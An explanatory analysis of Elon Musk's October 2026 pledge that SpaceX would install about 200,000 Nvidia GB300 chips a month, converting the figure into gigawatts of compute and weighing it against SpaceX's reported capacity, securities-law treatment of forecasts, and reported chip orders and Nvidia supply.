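# Musk's October 2026 pledge to install 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips a month at SpaceX

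## What Musk promised on 20 October 2026

On 20 October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, told investors that the company expected to install about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips a month for the rest of the year and to keep up that pace in 2027. GB300s are processors for training and running AI models. Musk also said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027. It had 1.7 gigawatts three weeks before he spoke. He planned to build enough electricity and cooling for 20 gigawatts so that neither would delay the chips.

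The target would increase capacity more than sevenfold in fifteen months, from 1.7 to 13 gigawatts. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, think SpaceX can reach it. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, they compare the target to all the data-center capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026.

Musk was speaking on SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call, the session in which a listed company's managers present results and take questions from analysts. SpaceX streamed it on X, its social network, from its Starlink factory in Bastrop, Texas (Wheatley, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, 2026). Gwynne Shotwell, the chief operating officer, and Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, sat at the same table. *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, carries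 Musk's opening remarks nearly word for word in translation. Translation preserves figures and dates better than shades of confidence, so the exact strength of his hedges is a bit uncertain.

### How a rocket company came to build AI data centers

SpaceX entered this business by buying xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which develops the Grok models. In 2024 xAI opened a data center named Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and it then began a larger one, Colossus 2, in the same area. SpaceX announced the acquisition on 2 February 2026, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026).

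SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, argued to investors that the company's reusable rockets and satellite factories could put huge amounts of AI computing into orbit cheaply, a case that had little to do with Memphis. SpaceX is still pursuing that plan and has asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates satellite communications in the US, to approve an orbital data center of up to a million satellites. The commission has so far only invited public comment. The October figures, however, are for Nvidia hardware in buildings on the ground.

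SpaceX rents some of that hardware to competitors. In the spring of 2026 it signed agreements that give outside customers access to computers at both Colossus sites, and Shotwell has named Google and Anthropic among the companies it is expanding for. A delay in Memphis would now hurt paying customers as well as Grok. By 金融界's figures, the entire AI division brought in about 52% of third-quarter revenue, which includes advertising, Grok subscriptions and the coding tool Cursor as well as rentals. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) therefore overstates the rental share for that quarter when it puts it at more than half of SpaceX's income.

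SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026, according to *Fortune* (Nusca, 2026). The listing makes the October figures easier to check, because SpaceX now has to file quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and its managers take questions from analysts every three months.

### Chips, racks and gigawatts

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but they also suit AI because training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell Ultra, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI hardware. The next generation is Vera Rubin.

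Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two GPUs to one conventional processor, so 200,000 GB300s could in principle mean 400,000 GPUs. Cardozo (2026), in *Elon Musk dijo que pasa hasta cuatro días a la semana*, a report from a Memphis newspaper, writes that Musk is aiming for approximately 200,000 GB300 *graphics processing units* a month. Counting each GB300 as one GPU is the natural reading and also the more cautious one.

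Nvidia's standard GB300 product is a rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet of servers that holds 72 GPUs and works as a single machine. Installing 200,000 GPUs a month would fill nearly 2,800 racks, so SpaceX would have to bring in, connect and start more than 90 racks every day.

For the end of 2027, Musk switched from chips to gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. It measures how much electricity a data center can use, but not how many calculations its machines perform. Chip counts have a worse problem, because a total such as "a million GPUs" can combine generations with very different performance. The Colossus clusters already mix three kinds of Nvidia system (H100, GB200 and GB300), according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Vera Rubin will add a fourth. Builders also tend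 to run out of power, and Musk told investors that electricity, cooling and infrastructure now limit the industry more than chip supply does.

A figure in gigawatts is still ambiguous. SpaceX reports *nameplate* compute, the power that the installed equipment is rated for, though the equipment may draw less at any given moment. Some companies count only the computers (the IT load), while others count the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses (the facility load). Musk did not say in his opening remarks which of these he meant by 13 gigawatts. If cooling and losses add even 10%, the two counts differ by more than a gigawatt.

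### The starting point

SpaceX put its nameplate compute at 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September 2026, up from 1.4 gigawatts three months before, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). On its August call, the company gave earlier figures of 1 gigawatt for the end of the first quarter and 0.4 gigawatts for the middle of 2025, according to its own transcript (SpaceX, 2026). Johnsen supplied the projections for the rest of 2026.

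| Date | Compute capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 0.4 GW | SpaceX's reported figure |
| 31 March 2026 | 1 GW | SpaceX's reported figure |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | SpaceX's reported figure |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | SpaceX's reported figure |
| 31 October 2026 | close to 2 GW | Johnsen's projection |
| 31 December 2026 | 2.5 to 3 GW | Johnsen's projection |
| 31 December 2027 | at least 13 GW | Musk's expectation |

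SpaceX added 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.3 in the third. Adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 would take an average of 2.5 gigawatts a quarter, about eight times the latest rate, so extrapolating from the past year can't justify the 2027 figure. Johnsen's projection for December would require the pace to increase immediately, with SpaceX adding 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2026, around three or four times what it added in the third.

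### What Musk said about each number

Musk's wording was softer than "pledge". 金融界 reports that he expects SpaceX to install 200,000 chips a month at the current rate of progress, and Cardozo calls this a goal. The figure covers the remaining months of 2026, which means November, December and arguably October, since Musk was speaking on the 20th. SpaceX would then install between 400,000 and 600,000 GB300s by New Year.

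The monthly pace is supposed to stay the same in 2027, but Musk immediately added that SpaceX would mainly install Vera Rubin systems that year. Cardozo's report omits this, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Musk said SpaceX would buy 2.4 million GB300s in 2027.

For 2027, when the chip changes to Rubin, Musk could have meant 200,000 GPUs of any kind, or as much computing as 200,000 GB300s provide, which would take fewer of the faster Rubin chips. A count of physical GPUs is the better reading, because he didn't mention equivalents and was plainly counting GB300s for 2026, though his wording doesn't rule out the other.

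"Install" is similarly ambiguous. A GPU can be on the site, in its rack, connected to power, or doing useful work, and weeks can separate each stage from the next. Musk spoke of chips that SpaceX would deploy. A fair test should count only chips that are running, since idle ones would provide no computing power for Grok or Anthropic.

Press accounts disagree most about the 13 gigawatts. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) gives only the smaller figure, about 10 gigawatts, as an addition during 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX raised its estimate to "~13GW in 2027", which sounds like 13 gigawatts of new capacity in a single year. If that were right, SpaceX would finish 2027 with around 16 gigawatts.

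Musk's arithmetic settles the matter. He was fairly confident of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027, he expected to start the year with about 3, and so he would be surprised by a total below 13. Thirteen is the total at the end of 2027 and ten is the amount added. (In August he had expected a total nearer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, so the October figure was a real increase.)

Musk's figure of "at least 13" gigawatts already assumes a good end to 2026. In the same passage, he said the year-end figure for 2026 might be anywhere from 2.5 to 3 gigawatts. If SpaceX started from 2.5 and added the full 10, it would have done everything Musk was fairly confident about and still fallen short of his minimum, at 12.5. That would be an impressive amount of construction, and it would be unreasonable to call it a failure.

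The 20 gigawatts Musk described are planned capacity for power, cooling and electrical equipment, with no promise of chips to match. He wants far more of this equipment than the GPUs need, so that a late transformer or cooling unit at one site doesn't leave finished racks idle. In October he spoke of *adding* 20 gigawatts during 2027. StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a machine-translated summary of the August call, gives 20 gigawatts as the cumulative total by the end of 2027. Musk may have raised the target between the two calls, or the translation may have blurred the difference. The two versions differ by whatever capacity SpaceX already has at the start of 2027, probably around 3 gigawatts. That difference matters much less than the one between 20 gigawatts of cooling and 20 gigawatts of compute. Musk said the chance of passing 20 gigawatts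 of compute in 2027 was small, though no longer zero.

He also gave a nearer milestone, which few headlines mentioned. SpaceX plans to finish a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units by the end of the second quarter, apparently of 2027, and Musk expects it to be the most powerful in the world. If a unit is one GPU, installing them all would take a little over two months at the promised pace. The cluster would be a good early test of the pledge because Musk specified its completion date, size and chip.

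Musk told investors that he often spends four days a week in Memphis, working day and night, to get Colossus 2 running. Cardozo gives the figure as "up to four days", which is weaker. Neither version contains anything to test. His time there is evidence of how much he cares about the project, but he might be there because the work is going well or because it isn't.

### What a forecast on an earnings call is worth in law

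None of this binds SpaceX. US law treats such a forecast as a *forward-looking statement*, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from most investor lawsuits over these statements. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. If the warnings are inadequate, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. For a spoken forecast, the company may refer listeners to a written document that lists the risks.

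At the start of the August call, SpaceX's head of investor relations, Andrea Williams, warned that results could differ materially from the company's expectations and pointed to its prospectus and quarterly report. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 30 September, SpaceX lists "future nameplate compute" among its forward-looking statements, along with its ability to obtain enough power and GPUs. It says these statements are not guarantees and that it does not intend to update them unless the law requires it. If the 2027 plan slips in March, investors may not learn of it until the next earnings call.

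The legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover statements about the present or the past, so ordinary liability rules apply to the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX reported. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own case. Musk's monthly chip figure mixes forecast and fact, because a forecast "at the current rate" also implies something about the current rate. Several federal appeals courts have declined to protect the factual part of such statements.

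Musk runs a real legal risk if he misstates what SpaceX has already built, but very little if he is too optimistic about December 2027. His figure of 1.7 gigawatts for existing capacity is therefore quite credible, while his forecast of 13 gigawatts is only as credible as the chips, buildings, power and money behind it.

### The claims to test

Some of these could come true while others fail:

1. SpaceX installs about 200,000 GB300s a month in the rest of 2026.
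2. Its nameplate compute reaches 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by 31 December 2026.
3. It installs about 200,000 GPUs a month during 2027, most of them Vera Rubin.
4. It completes the cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units by 30 June 2027.
5. It adds 20 gigawatts of power and cooling during 2027.
6. It has at least 13 gigawatts of compute in total on 31 December 2027.

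## How many gigawatts 200,000 chips a month adds up to

At 200,000 GB300s a month, SpaceX would add about 0.39 gigawatts of compute each month and end 2027 with roughly 7.5 gigawatts, short of Musk's minimum of 13. Switching in 2027 to Vera Rubin racks, which draw more power than GB300 racks, would raise the total to between 9 and 10.5 gigawatts. To reach 13, SpaceX would also have to install far more chips a month in 2027 than Musk said it would.

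### The power of one rack

The conversion depends mostly on how much electricity a full GB300 rack uses. Lenovo, which sells a rack built to Nvidia's design, rates it at 135 kilowatts of sustained load and up to 155 at peak. The server maker GIGABYTE lists up to 140 on its product page, *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Vertiv, which makes cooling and electrical equipment, designed its system for racks of up to 142 kilowatts, according to ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025). Apart from Lenovo's peak figure, these are within about 5% of each other. Dividing 140 kilowatts by the rack's 72 GPUs gives 1.94 kilowatts per GPU.

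The rack uses much more power than its GPUs alone. Nvidia's limit for each GPU is 1.4 kilowatts, so the 72 GPUs account for about 101 of the rack's 140 kilowatts. The 36 conventional processors use about another 11 kilowatts, based on Lenovo's figure of 300 watts each. Switches, network cards, fans and power conversion use the rest. Multiplying the number of chips by 1.4 kilowatts therefore underestimates the total by more than a quarter.

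One month of the pledge then works out as follows:

- 200,000 GPUs ÷ 72 GPUs per rack = 2,778 racks
- 2,778 racks × 140 kilowatts = 389,000 kilowatts, or 0.39 gigawatts

Lenovo's sustained and peak rack ratings would give 0.375 and 0.43 gigawatts, so the choice of rack power figure matters little compared with the gap to 13 gigawatts.

This 0.39 gigawatts and SpaceX's nameplate compute both measure IT load. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), SpaceX's second-quarter report defines nameplate compute as the GPUs installed at the end of the period multiplied by their "all-in" power draw, excluding cooling, power losses and other facility load. The measure is SpaceX's own and is not part of its audited accounts. SpaceX shortened the name from "nameplate compute draw" to "nameplate compute" in its third-quarter release but did not list this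 among its changes of definition, so the quarterly figures are probably still comparable.

Engineers compare facility load with IT load using *power usage effectiveness*, which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines as total facility power divided by the power of the IT equipment. For a new liquid-cooled site, a ratio of 1.1 would be excellent and 1.3 would be unimpressive. Within that range, a month's chips would need 0.43 to 0.51 gigawatts of electricity. At the same ratios, 13 gigawatts of nameplate compute would need 14 to 17 gigawatts at the site level, which makes Musk's plan for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling look less excessive.

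### From 1.7 gigawatts to the end of 2027

SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September 2026. Adding 0.39 gigawatts a month would bring it to 2.9 by New Year, or to 2.5 if that pace only began in November. Musk forecast 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for the end of the year, so his chip count and his forecast agree well.

The conversion also helps resolve some disagreements about what he and Johnsen said. Cape Fear Advisors compared three published transcripts of the October call. All three give roughly 200,000 GB300s a month in the prepared remarks, but in a later answer to a JPMorgan analyst, two give 220,000 and one gives 20,000. The 20,000 figure must be a transcription error, because that rate would add only 0.04 gigawatts a month, and SpaceX would end the year at about 1.8 gigawatts.

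The three transcripts differ on Johnsen's projection for the end of October. Two have 2.2 gigawatts and the third has nearly 2. Cape Fear Advisors think the lower figure fits the chip count better, assuming 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per processor, but the bottom of that range covers only the GPU itself. At 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, adding 200,000 in a month would take SpaceX to 2.1 gigawatts. That is about halfway between the two figures, so the calculation doesn't show which is correct.

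Musk's pledge is well above SpaceX's recent pace. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter, which is about 154,000 GPUs if they were all GB300s, or some 50,000 a month. SpaceX rounds its totals to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the monthly figure could be anywhere from about 35,000 to 70,000. In the second quarter it added 0.4 gigawatts, or about 206,000 GPUs on the same assumption, roughly the number Musk pledged to install each month.

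Musk nevertheless presented 200,000 a month as a continuation of the current rate. The average for July, August and September was too low for that, but it could be true if installations sped up sharply in the first three weeks of October.

If SpaceX kept up the pledged pace through 2027, twelve more months at 0.39 gigawatts a month would add 4.7 gigawatts, bringing its total to 7.5 by the end of the year (7.3 with Lenovo's sustained rating for the rack, 8.2 with its peak rating). That would be more than four times what SpaceX had in September 2026, but about 5.5 gigawatts short of Musk's minimum.

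Going from 2.9 to 13 gigawatts in twelve months requires adding 0.84 gigawatts a month, more than double the pledged pace. That is about 430,000 GB300 GPUs a month, or nearly 200 racks a day.

### Checking the power per GPU against SpaceX's own chips

All of this assumes that SpaceX's "all-in" power draw is close to the rack makers' figures. If the company used a much higher figure per GPU, 200,000 chips would add more than 0.39 gigawatts of nameplate compute, and the gap would be smaller.

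The filings for the share sale allow a rough check. According to The Decoder's reading of them, the Colossus sites have about 100,000 H100s, 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s, with at least 220,000 more GB300s planned. A server with eight H100s, the oldest of these chips, draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per GPU.

| Chips in the filings | Number | Power per GPU | IT load |
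|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 1.3 kW | 0.13 GW |
| GB200 | 110,000 | 1.7 kW | 0.19 GW |
| GB300 | 110,000 | 1.94 kW | 0.21 GW |
| GB300, planned | 220,000 | 1.94 kW | 0.43 GW |
| Total | 540,000 | 1.8 kW on average | 0.96 GW |

The complete list adds up to very nearly the 1 gigawatt that SpaceX reported for 31 March 2026. But the filings describe 220,000 of the listed chips as planned. Without them, the list comes to 0.53 gigawatts, and a nameplate figure of 1 gigawatt would imply more than 3 kilowatts per GPU.

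I would not conclude from this that SpaceX really uses 3 kilowatts.

At that rate, 200,000 GPUs a month would take SpaceX to about 3.6 gigawatts by New Year, well above Musk's forecast. More likely, SpaceX had already installed most of the "planned" GB300s by the end of March, or had other chips not counted in the filings.

A separate estimate is consistent with this. In *SpaceX*, the investment newsletter robonomics assumed that SpaceX was leasing out 325,000 GPUs, 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 95,000 at Colossus 2. It estimated that the facilities needed about 590 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU including cooling. Most of those chips are H100s and the similar H200s, which use less power than GB300s. The per-GPU figures in the table would put their IT load at about 480 megawatts, making the ratio of facility power to IT power a plausible 1.2.

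This check is rough because H100 counts differ, with robonomics putting 150,000 at Colossus 1 and The Decoder finding only about 100,000 across both sites. Still, under either count, there is little reason to think a GB300 adds far more than 2 kilowatts to SpaceX's total.

### What could close the gap

Even 220,000 GB300s a month would not be enough, because they would bring SpaceX to only 8.1 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Musk said "roughly" 200,000, and if the transcripts with 220,000 are right, he may have meant 200,000 as a floor.

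If each GB300 is one of Nvidia's two-GPU modules, SpaceX would be adding 0.78 gigawatts a month. Fifteen months at that rate would take it from 1.7 to 13.4 gigawatts, almost exactly what Musk promised.

This is probably a coincidence. At 0.78 gigawatts a month, SpaceX would have 4 gigawatts by New Year, or nearly 3.3 if it only started in November. Musk and Johnsen both expected 3 at most. The October projection doesn't fit that rate either, since even the higher version, 2.2 gigawatts, is an increase of only 0.5 in the month. The figures for 2026 make sense only if each GB300 counts as one GPU.

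Vera Rubin explains part of the gap. Its standard rack also holds 72 GPUs but draws 187 kilowatts in a setting that favors efficiency and 227 in one that favors speed, according to manishklach, a personal technical blog. That is 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, so 200,000 Rubin GPUs a month would add 0.52 to 0.63 gigawatts. If SpaceX installed only Rubin GPUs from January, it would finish 2027 with 9.1 to 10.4 gigawatts.

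Both ends of that range are somewhat uncertain. A blog is a weaker source for a rack's power than its manufacturer, and SpaceX may not use the standard rack anyway. According to SpaceX's transcript of the August call, Musk described a simplified Vera Rubin computer designed for SpaceX's AI satellites, which he also expected to deploy on the ground. That computer could draw a different amount of power. The top figure may also be too high, because Musk said SpaceX would *mainly* install Vera Rubin in 2027. If SpaceX installed GB300s for three more months before switching, the top figure would fall from 10.4 to 9.7 gigawatts.

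Even 220,000 GPUs a month, all of them Rubins at the higher setting from January, would give only 11.3 gigawatts.

Musk's 13 gigawatts doesn't appear to include cooling and losses. It includes the roughly 3 gigawatts he expected at New Year, which are nameplate compute. In August, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked him to confirm a forecast for "nameplate compute" at the end of 2027. Musk accepted the term and gave separate, larger numbers for power and cooling, with a target of 20 gigawatts, of which he expected about 15 to be ready. If the 13 gigawatts did include cooling and losses, and SpaceX's sites had a ratio of facility load to IT load of 1.3, the IT load would be 10 gigawatts, which Rubin racks could reach at the pledged pace.

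Chips from other makers are unlikely to supply the difference. Musk said in August that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia hardware, according to SpaceX. The company plans to make its own chips at a factory called Terafab but doesn't expect to mass-produce them until 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

| Assumption | Added per month in 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
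| 200,000 GB300s a month | 0.39 GW | 2.9 GW | 7.5 GW |
| 220,000 GB300s a month | 0.43 GW | 3.0 GW | 8.1 GW |
| 200,000 a month, Rubin from January at 187 kW a rack | 0.52 GW | 2.9 GW | 9.1 GW |
| 200,000 a month, Rubin from January at 227 kW a rack | 0.63 GW | 2.9 GW | 10.4 GW |
| 200,000 two-GPU modules a month | 0.78 GW | 4.0 GW | 13.4 GW |
| Pace needed for 13 GW | 0.84 GW | 2.9 GW | 13 GW |

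The remaining explanation is a rising pace, which the evidence favors in combination with Vera Rubin. To add 10 gigawatts in 2027 using only Rubin GPUs, SpaceX would have to install an average of 265,000 to 320,000 a month. It could reach that average by starting at 200,000 in January and increasing steadily to between 330,000 and 440,000 in December. SpaceX expects to quadruple its installation rate within a few months, so planning such an increase would not be absurd.

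But Musk told investors the monthly pace would stay the same in 2027. Most likely, 200,000 a month describes SpaceX's plans for the next few months, the 13 gigawatts comes from a separate plan for all of 2027, and Musk didn't reconcile the two when he spoke. If SpaceX kept up the pledged pace with Rubin GPUs, it would reach 9 or 10 gigawatts, which happens to fit Musk's August forecast of a total closer to 10 than to 5.

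Reports about SpaceX's orders don't settle the question. Knuhtsen and colleagues told their clients in June that an order for an extra 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2027 was being discussed in the supply chain. Ten gigawatts would be 3.2 to 3.9 million Rubin GPUs, well above the 2.4 million that SpaceX would install at 200,000 a month. Five gigawatts would be fewer than 2 million. (The Decoder's estimate in August, that SpaceX's expansion could take more than two million Rubin GPUs, was for the earlier and smaller target.)

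SpaceX could install exactly 200,000 GPUs a month throughout 2027 and still miss the 13 gigawatts by about 3, so it would need to install well over 200,000 a month to get there. If SpaceX reports 6 to 6.7 gigawatts for 30 June 2027, it will be keeping the monthly pledge with Rubin hardware, but it will have to add more than 6 gigawatts in the following six months to reach 13.

The cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units that Musk promised for the same date would account for a good part of that. If each unit is one GPU, the cluster would draw 1.1 to 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceX's total nameplate compute was 1.4 gigawatts in June 2026.

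### One month's chips as computing power

Gigawatts understate how much computing SpaceX would add, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Analysts often convert different chips into *H100 equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2,000 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, and a GB300 GPU at about 5,000 trillion. One GB300 therefore equals about 2.5 H100s, and the 200,000 pledged each month equal about 500,000. That is about five times the number of H100s that The Decoder found in SpaceX's filings.

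A gigawatt of H100 servers contains about 770,000 H100s. A gigawatt of GB300 racks has the peak speed of nearly 1.3 million H100s, and a gigawatt of Rubin racks should be faster. Real programs run well below peak speed, and how far below depends on the software and the network as well as the chip.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100 equivalents and that the total was doubling about every seven months. One month of SpaceX's installations, about 500,000 H100 equivalents, would add about 3% to that total. That percentage is somewhat too high, because the total has kept growing since the estimate. If it continued to double at the same rate, it would have been around 40 million by October 2026 and rising by about 4 million a month. SpaceX's installations would then be about an eighth of the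 world's monthly growth.

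## Can SpaceX get the chips?

SpaceX has probably lined up enough GB300s to install about 200,000 a month until early 2027. After that, it will depend on Vera Rubin, which Nvidia only began to ship in volume between August and October 2026. Keeping up the monthly pace would then take about a fifth of what Nvidia expects to sell to data centers in 2027, and reaching 13 gigawatts would take 25 to 31%. Musk says he has an understanding with Nvidia about a large share, which is weaker than a contract.

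### From the chip factory to Memphis

A GB300 passes through several companies before SpaceX can switch it on. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor to Nvidia's design and packages it with stacks of memory. Nvidia sells the packaged chip to an assembler such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, which builds it into a rack, then tests and ships the rack.

Nvidia decides how many GPUs each customer gets, and it has more willing buyers than chips. On its November earnings call, management said that all customers pay the same prices and that priority goes to those with sites ready and money in place, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation. That should help SpaceX if Musk does build more power and cooling than his GPUs need, but SpaceX could lose its chips if a building is late. Rents for the B300, the GPU inside a GB300, have risen more than 60% since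 launch, so Nvidia would easily find another buyer.

Outsiders can see very little of the supply chain between Nvidia and SpaceX. Nvidia reports data-center revenue for two groups, the largest cloud companies and everyone else, and gives no GPU counts. It has to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but if SpaceX buys finished racks, Nvidia's direct customer is the company that assembles them. Foxconn publishes its sales every month, as companies listed in Taiwan must, but doesn't say who bought what. SpaceX's nameplate compute, published quarterly, is the only regular public measure of what it has installed.

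### The 13,000-rack order

The most specific report of a SpaceX order came from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, a business newspaper. It reported on 20 July 2026 that SpaceX planned to install more than 13,000 GB300 racks and had hired a new supplier, Foxconn, to build them. *鸿海首度拿下SpaceX AI服务器代工订单，规模达520亿美元* (张), a Chinese account of that report, gives the order's value as $52 billion.

At 72 GPUs a rack, 13,000 racks hold 936,000 GPUs, enough for 4.7 months at the pledged pace. The $52 billion is 13,000 multiplied by an estimated $4 million a rack, so it isn't independent evidence for the rack count.

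Musk called the story "fake news" on X the same day, according to *Musk brands US$52 billion SpaceX-Foxconn Nvidia server order 'fake news'* (Hsiao, 2026). He could have meant the size of the order, the price, Foxconn's role or all three. The account is also inconsistent about Foxconn. At first, Foxconn has the order for all 13,000 racks, but later in the account SpaceX has raised its GB300 orders to about that number and approached Foxconn to discuss manufacturing. Foxconn, which doesn't comment on individual customers, said only that its orders for AI servers were strong. Dell and Supermicro had built SpaceX's AI servers until then, and they may well be building some of these.

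The rack count is more believable than Foxconn's share of it, because the count fits what SpaceX needed. In late September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI division would finish the year with nearly 1.44 million GPUs. Adding 660,000 over the last three months of the year means 220,000 a month, which matches the higher figure in the transcripts of the October call. Musk's pledge therefore repeated a plan that had been public for almost a month. That plan would use about 9,200 of the 13,000 racks by New Year.

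The remaining 3,800 racks would last SpaceX until the middle of February.

Delivery dates are less certain. 张 says the racks will ship between the second half of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, while IT之家, in *鸿海首度夺下SpaceX AI服务器代工订单，总价高达520亿美元* (2026), expects Foxconn to deliver in the fourth quarter. If all 13,000 racks arrived evenly from October to March, SpaceX would receive 156,000 GPUs a month. It would need at least 264,000 more GPUs over those six months to keep its pledge, and still more if some of the racks had arrived by September.

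If the order is as big as reported, it should eventually show up in Foxconn's accounts. Foxconn's earlier revenue forecasts left out SpaceX, and $52 billion over six to nine months would add $6 billion to $9 billion a month to its sales. The increase would be much smaller if SpaceX bought the GPUs itself and paid Foxconn only for assembly.

SpaceX has at least shown that it can get very large numbers of chips. IT之家 counted more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in May and more than 550,000 at Colossus 2 in July. If those GPUs account for the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX reported for June, they average 1.8 kilowatts each, which is about right for that mix of hardware.

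### Orders for 2027

The next known order is a lease that SpaceX signed on 1 December 2026. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a newsletter article on the filing, reports that a company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPU "pods" and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. The filing doesn't name the chip maker or the server builder. Nvidia is the obvious candidate for the chips because Musk promised to build only on Nvidia hardware, but the server builder could be any company.

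This lease is the later version of an October financing deal, so counting both would count the same chips twice. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reported that the October deal covered GPUs expected in the first half of 2027.

At the GB300's estimated price, $51.3 billion would buy about 920,000 GPUs. The true number is probably lower, since some of the money is for other equipment and Rubin racks almost certainly cost more. The lease could still cover Musk's planned cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units, due in the same half-year, even if each GPU cost twice as much as a GB300.

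| Reported supply | GPUs | Expected delivery | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 GB300 racks | 936,000 | Second half of 2026 to March 2027 | Musk denied the Foxconn order |
| Lease of up to $51.3 billion | 920,000 at most | From the first half of 2027 | Filing doesn't name the chip maker or assembler |
| Extra 5 to 10 GW | 1.6 to 3.9 million, if all Rubin | 2027 | Only under discussion in June |

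The first two entries add up to nearly 1.9 million GPUs. SpaceX would need 1.8 million to install 200,000 a month from October 2026 through June 2027, so the two entries would be just enough if they didn't overlap and Rubin cost no more than the GB300. But Rubin will probably cost more, and the entries may overlap, since both could include deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

Only the third entry covers the second half of 2027, and Knuhtsen and colleagues reported it to their clients as talk in the supply chain. If it became a firm order near the top of that range, it would be more than enough for the monthly pledge.

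### How much of Nvidia's output SpaceX would take

Nvidia reports its sales in dollars rather than GPUs, so SpaceX's share of them has to be estimated from prices. At $4 million a rack, 200,000 GB300s a month would cost about $33 billion a quarter. Some of that would go to the assembler and other suppliers. If Nvidia received three-quarters, which is a guess, SpaceX would account for about $25 billion of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

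Nvidia had data-center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At the pledged pace, SpaceX would account for 23% of that revenue, or 31% if Nvidia received the whole price of each rack.

SpaceX's share of the Blackwell generation would be larger still. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. The other $88 billion of data center revenue came from Blackwell systems, networking and other products. If Nvidia had earned all of it from GB300 racks at $3 million each, it would have sold about 700,000 GPUs a month. Actual output of Blackwell Ultra must have been lower, so SpaceX's 200,000 would be at least 29% of it on these assumptions.

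SpaceX plans to install about four times as many GB300s a month as it averaged in the third quarter. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $89 billion in the previous quarter, before Rubin shipped in volume, so sales of everything other than Rubin had stopped growing. The extra chips would therefore have to come out of other customers' share. The biggest cloud companies are now moving to Rubin, and Nvidia can sell SpaceX the GB300s they no longer want.

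The increase would be abrupt. Nvidia expects the leading AI labs to provide about 15% of its data-center revenue this fiscal year, according to 东方财富网. In the latest quarter, that share would have been $16 billion for all the labs combined, well below what SpaceX alone would spend at the pledged pace. This doesn't refute the pledge, because Nvidia may count SpaceX as a cloud company rather than an AI lab, since it rents out its computers, and a yearly average would hide a surge in the last few months.

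Musk told investors in August that SpaceX's understanding with Nvidia was that it would get "a very significant percent of their GPUs" in 2027, according to SpaceX's transcript. An analyst had asked how confident he was about permits, chips and turbines.

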